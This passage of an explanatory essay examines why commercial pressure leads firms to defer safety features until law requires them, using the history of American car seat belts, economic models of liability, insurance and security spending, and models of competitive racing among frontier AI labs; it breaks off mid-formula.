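# Why commercial pressure defers safety features until they are legally required

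## What it means to defer a safeguard, and how to recognise it

Firms often sell a product for years without a protective feature that later becomes standard. They usually say the feature does not yet justify its cost. Sometimes they are right, but in other cases they add the feature only when a law requires it. Seat belts in American cars are an early and well-documented case.

In September 1955 the Ford Motor Company launched its 1956 models with a safety advertising campaign. Stronger door latches and a recessed steering wheel came with every car, but seat belts cost extra. On the price list in Gardiner's *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives*, a package of two front belts, a padded instrument panel and padded sun visors cost $27, and the padding alone cost $18. That puts the belts at $9, the price also given in The Henry Ford's museum record, *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important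 Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*. Buyers were less indifferent than AIER, an American free-market research institute, suggests when it says that very few took the $27 offer. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, the US regulator of vehicle safety), puts the share of 1956 Fords ordered with belts at 11.2 percent, and quotes a Ford press release that put it at one buyer in seven. Chevrolet still outsold Ford that season, and by late summer Ford's advertisements no longer mentioned safety. American makers did not fit lap belts to the front seats of all new cars until 1964 or 1965, according to Kahane's NHTSA history, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015).

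### Terms

A *safeguard* is a feature, process or piece of equipment meant to prevent or limit harm. *Deferral* means leaving out an available safeguard against a known hazard until a binding requirement or a serious loss forces a firm to add it. A firm that holds back an untried device, or that has no reason to suspect a danger, is not deferring.

An *external cost* is harm from a product that falls on others and that its maker does not pay for. In the early 1950s the US Air Force found that car crashes were the main cause of admission to its hospitals. It bore the cost of treatment and lost manpower, and carmakers did not reimburse it. Firms give external costs little or no weight when deciding about a safeguard.

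*Lead time* is the time between deciding to build a safeguard and having it work. Ford faced this delay immediately. Robert McNamara, head of the Ford Division, told a House subcommittee in 1956 that buckle makers used to supplying about 50 a month for aircraft suddenly faced orders for 1,000 a day, and that Ford could not keep its dealers in stock.

*Safety capacity* is the equipment, staff and procedures, built before the need is certain, that make it possible to switch on a safeguard when it is needed. In 1961, for example, New York State required new cars to have anchorages for seat belts but not the belts themselves. The anchorages protected nobody on their own, but they made belts easier and safer to install. Without them, a garage mechanic needed about two hours to drill through the floor and bolt the belts down, and a home mechanic risked piercing a fuel line.

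### How a safeguard spreads

Safeguards tend to spread in steps, each binding more firms than the last. The table lists the steps in their usual order, with the dates Ronan and Kahane give for lap belts.

| Step | What happens | Lap belts in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Someone designs the device and shows that it can work | A patent in 1885; belts in civil aircraft by 1920 |
| Optional extra | Buyers can have it if they pay | Ford and Chrysler, 1955–56, after an early attempt by Nash in 1949 |
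| Voluntary commitment | Firms promise it in public, with no legal penalty if they break the promise | The nearest thing was a set of specifications from the Society of Automotive Engineers in November 1955, which no maker had to follow |
| Rating requirement | A testing body withholds its best score from products without it | No federal crash ratings until 1979 |
| Legal rule | A legislature or regulator makes it compulsory | Wisconsin in 1961; about half the states by 1964; a federal rule in February 1967 |
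| Compliance date | New products must meet the rule | 1 January 1968 for cars; 1 July 1971 for light trucks |

Few safeguards go through every step, and firms sometimes add one before the law requires it. Kahane notes that manufacturers often installed a technology years before the federal date for it. They installed seat belts before the federal rule but after the first state laws, so whether they acted voluntarily depends on which law is meant. Once half the states required belts, a manufacturer that wanted to leave them out would presumably have had to build two versions of each car.

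The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse, but a rule that a regulator has issued may not be in force yet. Federal officials proposed the belt standard in December 1966, issued it in February 1967 and set the compliance date for January 1968. During the eleven months after it was issued, federal law still allowed carmakers to sell new cars without belts. Factories need lead time, but the delay also gives opponents time to have the rule amended, postponed or withdrawn. With airbags, the postponements went on for two decades. Kahane's summary of the federal standards on occupant protection gives only the highlights and omits proposals and rules that officials cancelled or changed before they took effect.

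A safety rule can be withdrawn even after it takes effect. From September 1973, NHTSA required most new cars to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. It dropped the requirement in October 1974.

### Four tests for deferral

Hindsight makes every late safeguard look like a scandal. Four conditions together separate deferral from reasonable waiting:

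1. The safeguard existed and worked at the time.
2. The industry knew of the hazard.
3. Someone proposed the safeguard and the firms refused it.
4. Adoption followed a requirement and not a fall in cost.

Seat belts meet the condition that a safeguard must work, with some reservations. In 1955 Ford matched each of 81 crashed cars with belts to a crashed car without them, by make, weight, year, seating position and type of crash. The belts reduced injuries of any degree by about 60 percent. The sample was small, but a Cornell University study of 1,039 survivors of light-aircraft crashes had already suggested that belts reduce injuries. Many of the belts on sale were inadequate, however. Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands in 1956 and failed 26, including belts that dealers offered as options on Chevrolets and Packards. Lap belts also did less in head-on crashes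 than their advocates had hoped, because they hold the hips but leave the head free to swing forward.

Seat-back locks, another device from the same years, show why it is worth being strict on this point. Two-door cars had folding front seats, and from 1 January 1968, the same day as the belt rule, a federal standard required locks to keep the seat backs upright in a crash. In a 1987 evaluation, NHTSA compared injury and death rates before and after the locks were introduced, and compared 42 matched pairs of crash dummies in sled tests with and without them. It found no measurable benefit, so a carmaker that had refused to fit the locks in 1960 would have been right.

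After December 1954, nobody in Detroit could plead ignorance of the danger of being thrown out of a car in a crash. That month, Cornell's crash-injury project published an analysis of accident reports from police and doctors, which found that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Many drivers believed it was safer to be "thrown clear". About 38,000 people a year were dying on American roads.

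Carmakers refused doctors' requests for standard seat belts. The Colorado State Medical Society called for belts as standard equipment in all cars in 1953, according to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation, and the American College of Surgeons asked manufacturers for adequate belts in February 1955. The engineering vice-president of General Motors (GM), the largest carmaker, replied that the company did not plan to provide them. A committee of the Automobile Manufacturers Association, chaired by GM's safety engineer, concluded that it would be unethical to recommend belts until the facts were known. Ford and Chrysler rejected that report, and the association never released it. By the end of 1955 GM was selling belts as an option, like every other carmaker, but the whole industry refused to make them standard for another eight or nine years.

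The condition about cost is the hardest to judge. The order of events suggests that state law drove adoption: Wisconsin acted in 1961, about half the states had followed by 1964, and the makers had belts in every new car by 1964 or 1965. But prices were falling over the same period. A belt on Consumers Union's approved list in 1956 cost about $10 before installation. Time's *Autos the Belts Have Fastened* reported that by the early 1960s petrol stations were selling and installing belts for $5.95 each, and the industry already expected them to be standard by 1965. Ronan lists high cost among the obstacles to adoption but concludes elsewhere that no cost barrier existed. The two statements are consistent if the first is about drivers and the second about manufacturers, for whom a belt cost about $5 even in 1956. The total for a whole fleet was still large (more than $37.5 million for Ford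 to put five belts in every car), but manufacturers could have acted before the cost fell. On balance, the belt looks like a case of deferral that ended mainly because of state law, with falling prices helping.

Comparing seat belts with door latches strengthens the conclusion that manufacturers deferred belts. The 1954 Cornell report recommended both seat belts and stronger door latches to reduce ejections. Manufacturers fitted better latches to their 1955 and 1956 cars, though no law required them to, and kept strengthening them. Doors came open in 43 percent of the crashes Cornell recorded among cars built before 1956, and in 12 percent among the 1967 and 1968 models. The federal latch standard took effect only in 1968, so latches were not deferred. The companies treated the two devices differently despite having the same evidence about ejection. One likely reason is that a latch needs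 no action from the driver and doesn't remind anyone of a crash. According to one critic, GM believed that anything that made driving look less than fun was bad for business.

### Rival explanations

Three other explanations can account for a late safeguard, and any case of supposed deferral has to survive them.

**The safeguard did not work yet.** Seat-back locks are one example. Another is the windscreen with a plastic inner layer, which was meant to prevent cuts from broken glass. In 1980, it would have been plausible but wrong to accuse manufacturers of deferring it. They put it in more than 200,000 cars in the mid-1980s, but in crash data from New York and Pennsylvania, 4.38 percent of drivers behind the new windscreens had bleeding injuries, against 3.76 percent in comparable cars with ordinary ones. The plastic also wore badly and was expensive to replace, and manufacturers stopped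 using it after 1987.

The car industry said that buyers did not want seat belts, and it had some evidence. Nash put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 were in use. George Romney, a car executive, told Congress in 1957 that customers had wanted dealers to take them out. But Ford's experience suggests there was reasonable demand for a new option. Eleven percent of its customers ordered belts at first, compared with 4 percent for power steering and 6 percent for tinted glass in their first years as options, and a shortage of buckles may have held belt orders down. It is also unclear whether the safety campaign reduced Ford's sales. Its factory sales fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, while the industry's fell by 26.6 percent.

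Nearly nine in ten Ford buyers chose not to buy seat belts, and across the industry probably no more than 5 to 7 percent of buyers bought them. The Henry Ford's *Buckling Up* recounts that most Americans refused to wear belts even after they became standard. This undermines Ronan's estimate that ten years of delay caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. The estimate multiplies Ford's own projection of 20,000 lives saved a year by ten, which assumes that every car on the road would have had belts from the start and that people would have worn them. It is less clear how much buyers' indifference excuses the delay, since many of them had been told that a belt would trap them in a burning car, when fire followed only about two in every thousand crashes that caused injury.

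**Regulators were slow for reasons of their own.** Until 1966 no federal body had the power to set safety standards for cars in general. The nearest thing was a bill to require safety features on cars that the government bought. The House of Representatives passed it in three successive sessions from 1959, but it stalled in the Senate until 1964. According to Albaum, the senator who could release it then did so in exchange for help with a bill on medical care for commercial fishermen. None of that delay had to do with the cost of safety features, but the car industry and the Eisenhower administration had also told Congress that the bill was unnecessary. Political inertia and commercial pressure often occur together, and the record does not always show how much of a delay each caused.

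### Cars and AI models

The question now arises for two newer kinds of product. A partly automated car (Level 2 on the industry's scale) steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, which can do tasks as varied as writing software and answering scientific questions.

Safeguards for frontier models were still mostly voluntary at the start of 2026. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that had published or updated a safety framework during 2025, and found that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. The report also describes a dilemma for governments, which the car cases illustrate. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, as happened with seat-back locks, while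 waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed, as happened with seat belts.

A car rarely changes much after a customer buys it, so a safeguard that the factory leaves out is usually missing for the life of the vehicle unless the owner pays the *retrofit cost*, the cost of adding it to a product already built. By contrast, a company that serves a model from its own data centre can change it daily and give every user a new safeguard overnight, provided it has already built the safety capacity to do so.

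## How one firm decides to wait

How easily a safeguard can go into a product after sale matters a great deal to a firm that is deciding whether to install it now. Waiting can cost the firm money in two ways. Some of the harm that the safeguard would have prevented comes back to the firm as compensation or lost custom, and a later rule may force the firm to add the safeguard to products it has already sold. A firm that looks only at its own money installs now only if

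**C < sH + pR ÷ (1 + r)ᵀ**

- *C* is the cost of installing the safeguard now.
- *H* is the harm it would prevent during the time the firm would otherwise wait, and *s* is the share of that harm the firm pays for.
- *p* is the chance that a later rule makes the firm add the safeguard to products already sold, and *R* is the retrofit cost.
- *r* is the yearly interest rate and *T* the number of years until the retrofit. Dividing by (1 + *r*)ᵀ discounts the future bill, which means converting it into today's money.

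Society's test has the same form, except that *s* equals one, because somebody bears all of the harm even if the firm does not.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a camera that watches the driver costs $100 a car, and a maker is about to build a million cars, so fitting them all would cost $100 million. Over three years the cameras would prevent $150 million of harm, a fifth of which the maker would otherwise pay for. After three years, a rule requires the camera. In one version of the example, the rule covers only new cars. In another, there is an even chance that it also covers cars already sold, which would cost $200 each to retrofit. The interest rate is 5 percent.

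| | Later rule covers new cars only | Later rule may reach cars already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of installing now | $100 million | $100 million |
| Maker's share of the harm | $30 million | $30 million |
| Expected retrofit bill, discounted | None | $86 million |
| Maker's total cost of waiting | $30 million | $116 million |
| Maker's choice | Wait | Install |
| Whole harm over three years | $150 million | $150 million |
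| Society's choice | Install | Install |

If the maker has to retrofit, it will pay $200 million. That is about $173 million in today's money, and half of that is $86 million. The table omits the cost of putting cameras in future models because the maker will have to pay it once the rule takes effect, whatever it does now.

A rule that exempts products already sold therefore rewards delay. Cars built before the compliance date never need cameras, and in the example every million of them saves the maker $70 million, which is the cost of the cameras minus the maker's share of the harm. If the maker sells a million cars a year, it would gain by spending anything less than $70 million to delay the date by a year.

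Regulators still have good reasons not to order retrofits of old products. In the example, a retrofit costs $200, twice as much as factory fitting, and owners have to bring their cars in. But the threat of an order can be enough. If the maker thinks the chance of an order, *p*, is above about 41 percent, it installs the camera at the factory for $100 and no retrofit is needed. The maker has to believe the threat, though, because *p* is only its own guess.

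### What buyers can see and will pay for

So far the camera has brought in no income. If buyers would pay more for a car with one, the maker can set that income against the cost. An extra $70 a car would let it break even on installing the camera, even without the threat of a retrofit.

Whether buyers will pay for a safeguard depends on what they know and whom it protects. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. In the simplest economic models of customer accidents, buyers know the risks and pay less for a dangerous product, so the maker loses money on every hazard it leaves in, and legal liability adds little incentive. More realistic models give mixed results, but makers tend to take too little care when buyers cannot see how safe a product is. A firm's reputation can make up for some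 of that ignorance. Third parties don't buy the product, so they have no payment to withhold. A driver camera, for example, protects pedestrians as well as the driver, but the driver has much less reason to pay for the pedestrians' protection.

Seat belts show that buyers can also undervalue their own protection. In *Auto Safety Regulation*, Arnould and Grabowski (1981) noted that fewer than 20 percent of car occupants used belts, although several studies had found them highly effective. They examined two explanations for the market's failure: poor information and costs that fall on others. More information would help uninformed buyers, but it would not give a well-informed driver any reason to pay for a stranger's safety.

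A seller may not be fully paid for making its product safer, even when its customers are businesses that understand the risks. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that rents out a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The agencies suffer when the model gives bad advice. The provider can reduce those errors with extra safety training, which benefits every agency, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the access fees it negotiates. It may therefore invest less than would maximize the industry's total profit. Tsoy covers frequent, lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophes, most of whose victims would probably not be customers.

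### Liability, and the firm that could not pay

Courts can raise *s* by making a firm pay for the harm it causes. If they did so perfectly, the firm's test and society's would be the same. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has worked out why they fall short. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, society wants the level of care *x* that minimises

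**x + p(x)h**

where *x* is also what the care costs, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident at that level of care and *h* is the harm if one happens. A firm that faces only liability minimises something else:

**x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)**

Here *q* is the chance that victims sue, and *y* is the value of everything the firm owns. Victims may not sue if they cannot trace the harm to its source, or if the harm is spread across so many people that none of them has a reason to go to court. The firm cannot pay more than *y*, however large the harm.

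In another invented example, a disaster would cost $10 billion, the firm has $2 billion, and there is an even chance that victims sue. The firm's expected penalty is $1 billion, so *s* is one tenth. If the disaster would cost $200 billion instead, the expected penalty would still be $1 billion and the firm would take no more care.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Such a utility may build a plant that it should not build, and may then spend too little on safety. Shavell finds that under strict liability, where an injurer pays whether or not it was careless, an injurer with few enough assets takes no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

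A negligence rule works better than strict liability because a firm that takes proper care avoids liability completely, instead of only lowering its chance of having to pay. Firms then take the right amount of care even when their assets are somewhat smaller than the harm they could cause. But the rule encourages firms to add a new safeguard only if courts consider it careless to leave it out, and courts are probably less likely to do so while no other firm has it.

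However, Trout notes, drawing on work by the economist Randolph Beard, that a nearly insolvent firm could even take too much care. Money it spends on safety is money it might have lost to its victims anyway, so safety is in effect cheaper for it. This effect is small when an accident is unlikely, so it does little to correct the neglect of rare disasters. Trout also cites studies of environmental damage that find strong evidence that firms take less care when they could not pay for the harm. For a large company, the problem arises only with very large harms. A carmaker can usually pay for a crash, but an AI company might not be able to pay for a major cyberattack carried out with its model.

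These weaknesses are the main economic case for safety rules, which bind a firm whatever it owns and whether or not anyone sues. But a regulator usually knows less than the firm about the firm's own risks. In the 1983 model, the regulator can set only one standard for everybody, based on the average risk, so the safest firms have to do too much and the most dangerous are allowed to do too little. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. It is often best to use both, with a rule that sets a minimum and liability that pushes the more dangerous firms beyond it. When firms could pay for only a small part of the harm, or victims would rarely sue, liability adds nothing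 to the rule.

### When an insurer can act as a regulator

Insurance could in principle solve the problem of a firm that cannot pay for a disaster it causes. A well-funded insurer would charge an annual premium that reflected the whole risk, and would charge less if the firm installed the safeguard.

Firms have little reason to buy such liability insurance, however. Shavell's 1986 paper gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If that person bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Someone who dislikes risk may still buy cover if they have enough assets. An injurer who cares only about average returns, as economists usually assume of large firms, buys none. Lawmakers therefore have to make the insurance compulsory if they want it to protect third parties.

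Compulsory insurance can make things worse if the insurer cannot see what the firm is doing. A firm that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them, a problem known as moral hazard. Shavell distinguishes between equipment and conduct. An insurer can easily check that a safety device is installed and set the premium to match, but it may not be able to tell how well a utility trains its reactor operators. By that reasoning, an insurer could easily base a premium on whether a car has a camera, but would struggle to base one on how diligently staff review an AI system's alerts.

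In Trout's framework, insurance reduces harm only if something has already pushed firms into taking too little care and the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. Insurers can inspect a firm, leave it to bear part of each loss, refuse cover or pay for safety research. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. But critics have documented insurers that charged too little to win business or helped clients avoid liability through superficial compliance.

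For frontier AI, Trout proposes a narrow mandate requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer they own jointly. None could use an insurer it owned alone. He thinks this is unlikely unless governments intervene. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which gives him an interest in the conclusion, though he states that the company did not fund the research. He also acknowledges a limit that seems more serious, which is that liability insurance covers only what the law already makes a firm liable for. It can deal with a firm's inability to pay, but not with harm the law never assigns to the firm.

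### The value of waiting

The calculation so far assumes that every figure is known. A firm often does not know whether a safeguard works or how quickly its price will fall, and then waiting has value in itself. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). It applies when a firm cannot recover the money it invests, does not know what the investment will return, and could invest later instead. Such a firm holds something like a financial option, which is a right to invest but not an obligation. Investing now uses up the option, so the expected benefit must exceed the cost by at least the option's value.

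If the camera in the earlier example has an even chance of preventing $300 million of harm over three years and an equal chance of preventing none, it still prevents $150 million on average. A one-year trial would show whether it works. This calculation counts all of the harm and ignores interest.

Installing now costs $100 million and brings an average gain of $50 million. Waiting for the trial gives up the first year's protection, but the maker then pays only if the camera works, in which case it still prevents $200 million over the other two years. What this is worth depends on the cost of fitting it late:

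| Cost of fitting after the trial | Average gain from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million, because cameras have become cheaper | $70 million | Wait |
| $100 million, as now | $50 million | No difference |
| $200 million, because the cars are already on the road | None | Install now |

A firm gains most from waiting when it can add a safety feature cheaply later. It can reduce that later cost by designing the product in advance to accept the feature, as with New York's seat belt anchorages.

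The example also shows how a firm can misuse the argument for waiting. The maker pays for only a fifth of the harm. Even if the trial succeeds and cameras become cheap, fitting them would cost the maker $60 million and save it $40 million, so it would still refuse. Its call for more evidence might be sincere, and might even be right for society, but no trial result would change its decision.

### Selling first and fixing later

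*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a vendor that chooses when to release a program with bugs in it and how much to spend on fixing them afterwards. The vendor pays to write a patch once, and copying it for every user costs almost nothing, so the larger the market, the more it gains by releasing early and patching later. A maker of physical goods pays for each repair separately, so the size of its market doesn't affect the quality it chooses. With comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist in physical goods would, but also spends more on fixing them.

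In the same model, however, the monopolist releases its program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, presumably because it cannot charge users for everything they would gain from having it sooner. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a rival. The firm with the more valuable product then released it earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and patched it more, but customers got better value overall. *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (2011) is similarly favourable to patching, provided that patches are cheap for customers to install or for the vendor to develop.

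Patching makes *R* very small, so the threat of a compulsory retrofit has little effect, and waiting again costs the maker in the worked example little more than $30 million. For ordinary bugs, selling first and patching later does little damage, because the people who put up with the bugs also benefit from the early release. The case for selling first is much weaker when the harm falls on people who never used the product, or when a patch cannot undo it.

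Lead time weakens it further, because a retrofit that costs little to distribute can still take years to develop. If a monitoring system takes two years to develop, an AI company that starts work after the first serious incident leaves its users and everyone else exposed for two more years, however fast it can then send the system out. The harm in those years belongs in *H*.

### How much of an expected loss is worth spending

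A firm either fits a camera or leaves it out, but it can buy computer security in any amount. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much it should buy. In their model, *L* is the firm's loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks, and *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. The expected loss is therefore *vL*. Spending *z* lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S(z, v)*, and each further dollar achieves less than the one before. The firm chooses *z* to maximise

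**[v − S(z, v)]L − z**

The firm should stop spending when one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is less than 1/*e* (about 37 percent) of the expected loss.

One of their numerical cases shows why the fraction is so low. Suppose an attack is certain to succeed without extra protection, *L* is $400,000, and spending *z* dollars divides the chance of success by 1 + *z*/100,000. The firm does best to spend $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. That halves the chance of a breach, and the firm accepts the remaining risk because reducing it further would cost more than it saved. In their other family of functions, the most exposed information is so expensive to protect that the firm does best to spend nothing on it.

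The 37 percent ceiling does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed functions that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but justify spending up to 50 percent of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, the figure can approach 100 percent. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm already has basic security and so faces no new fixed costs. They exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, so the ceiling does not apply to spending on something whose theft would be a disaster.

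The model also includes only the firm's own loss. Suppose the firm in the numerical case bears a fifth of the $400,000, as the carmaker does with its harm, and the people whose data it holds bear the rest. *L* is now $80,000. The first dollar of security prevents only 80 cents of the firm's own loss, so the firm does best to spend nothing, rather than a fifth of the $100,000 that is still best for everyone together. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) makes the general point that private firms may rationally spend too little on security when costs fall on others.

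### When "premature" is the right word

We can check a firm's claim that a safeguard is premature by repeating the firm's calculation with all of the harm included. If waiting is still the better choice, the firm is right, as anyone who called seat-back locks premature in 1960 would have been. Waiting can be better when the safeguard may not work and somebody is testing it, when its price is falling fast and little harm will occur in the meantime, or when the need is uncertain and the firm could add the safeguard quickly and cheaply once the need became clear.

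If counting all the harm would change the firm's decision from "wait" to "install", then calling installation "premature" means only that other people bear the harm of the delay. The maker in the worked example is in this position when the later rule covers only new cars.

Outsiders seldom see a firm's figures, but they can often see how it behaves while it waits. A firm with a real option to wait has reason to pay for a trial, to say what result or price would persuade it, and to prepare to fit the safeguard later. If it does none of this, its share of the harm is probably too small for any evidence to change its decision.

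The check can have different results for two devices under the same rule. Arnould and Grabowski studied a federal requirement that new cars from 1982 protect their occupants automatically, with either self-fastening belts or airbags. They found that the benefits of the automatic belts far exceeded the cost, but the results for airbags were much more mixed. On those figures, a carmaker in 1981 could reasonably argue that airbags, but not the belts, were premature.

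## How competition changes the decision

A firm's own figures can favour a safeguard, and the firm may still leave it out because a rival would profit if it went first. Take the carmaker from the worked example, in the version where a later rule may reach cars it has already sold. Fitting cameras cost it $100 million and waiting cost it $116 million, so it fitted them. Now give it one rival with the same figures. If only one of the two fits cameras, that maker has to charge more, and some of its buyers go to the other. Suppose this moves $30 million of profit between them. The maker's total cost then depends on what both of them do:

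| | Rival installs | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Maker installs | $100 million | $130 million |
| Maker waits | $86 million | $116 million |

Whatever the rival does, the maker saves $14 million by waiting. The rival has the same reason to wait, so each pays $116 million, when each would have paid $100 million if both had installed the feature. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law requiring both makers to install the feature would save each of them $16 million, so a firm in this position may sincerely ask for such a law even though it won't install the feature alone.

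The result depends on how many buyers leave. If the profit at stake were below $16 million, each maker would install the camera regardless of what the other did. If buyers preferred the car with the camera, the maker that installed it would gain profit, and competition would lead makers to install it sooner. Ford's sales in 1956 suggest that its safety campaign neither attracted nor drove away many buyers.

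### A race with a shared danger

The formal study of AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies such a race and compares the speed of rival AI labs with the speed they would choose under a common rule.

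The race starts with a model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field, a span Gan calls the takeoff period. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months, and the lab chooses what share to use for making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

The danger from AI models rises with their capability. Some of it comes from using a powerful model, and some from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both, and its results accumulate month by month. A lab that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the dangers of that level. With Gan's baseline figures, the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the added danger from longer exposure,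 so delay makes everyone safer.

A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them have at stake. If none happens, one lab wins a commercial prize, and the others keep their ordinary business. Each lab tries to maximise

**S × e^(−rT) × (B + wΠ)**

- *S* is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe.
- *T* is the number of months the lab takes to finish, and *r* is the monthly discount rate.
- *B* is the value of the business it keeps whoever wins.
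- *Π* is the prize and *w* the lab's chance of winning it.

Going slower raises *S* but lowers *w*, because the lab finishes later. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

Suppose one more month of delay would lower the total hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period) by *V*. If all the labs slow down together, they get all of *V*. They lose one month's discounting, *r*, and the prize still goes to one of them, so they accept the delay when *V* is at least *r*.

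A lab that slows down alone, as one of *N*, reduces only its own share of the hazard, so it gets *V* ÷ *N*. It loses *r* and also part of its chance at the prize, which Gan works out as κ(*N* − 1)π ÷ *N*. Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition for a racing lab to accept the month:

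**V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

With three labs, *r* at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the right-hand side comes to about 8.3 percent. A month of delay has to do 33 times as much good before a racing lab will accept it as it would under a common rule. The consequences for speed and risk are large:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
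|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in its pure form would nearly halt capability research while letting computing power grow. No government is likely to impose that, and the version with a 12-month limit removes much less of the risk.

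The labs race because each wants the prize and counts only a third of the danger it adds, since the rest falls on its rivals. Gan tries to measure how much of the racing is due to the contest for the prize. Ending the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and ending the contest then brings only 39 percent of the improvement. Because the two causes multiply each other, neither figure is the true share. Their average is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

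One lab can do little by itself. If it cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about 27 percent as large as the same restriction would achieve if it bound everyone. When one lab slows down slightly, the others also slow a little if the prize is large compared with their ordinary business, but speed up if it is small. A promise by all three to keep to the slow pace would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

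In the model, the race also ends if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, since no lab can then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave some research out, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors, so Gan treats this as an ideal case.

### What Gan's figures rest on

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability. The comparison with 69 months therefore illustrates how large the gap could be in one scenario, and is not a forecast of how long either path would take.

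The direction of the result is more robust than its size. When Gan doubles the assumed takeoff period to 36 months, a common rule extends it to 84, and the contest still explains most of the difference in risk. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, however, no strength of contest makes labs settle at 50 percent, and at the contest's original strength they race even harder. No strength works either when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because the labs' impatience and neglect of each other's losses push them past 50 percent even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give medians of 5 to 10 percent, although the respondents were not asked to assume a full-speed race.

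Higher risk can also stop a race. In another 2026 model that Gan discusses, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms advancing towards a safety threshold that keeps rising. The firms can race for ever when the risk is low, but they must eventually stop if it is high enough.

The main limit of Gan's model for explaining why firms leave out safeguards is that it fixes each lab's safety effort, so labs cannot choose to skimp on it. The model also omits what customers pay during the race, so a lab that could choose would move the computing power that serves its customers into safety research. AI companies plainly do not behave this way, and Gan acknowledges that the restriction matters.

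The model bears indirectly on safeguards, because it shows competition reducing their benefit rather than keeping them out. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Under a common rule it would be 4 percent. Labs also speed up when safety methods improve. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but it falls only to 66 percent once the labs speed up. Across the cases with better methods, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

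Slower development also gives firms more lead time. A monitoring system that takes two years to build could be finished during a 30-month takeoff, but not during an 18-month one.

### When customers' rivalry improves safety

Gan's labs suffer from each other's disasters. In Tsoy's model of a provider that rents a language model to competing travel agencies, each agency pays for its own mistakes, and competition can raise spending on safety. The companies act in this order:

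1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

**c = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β**

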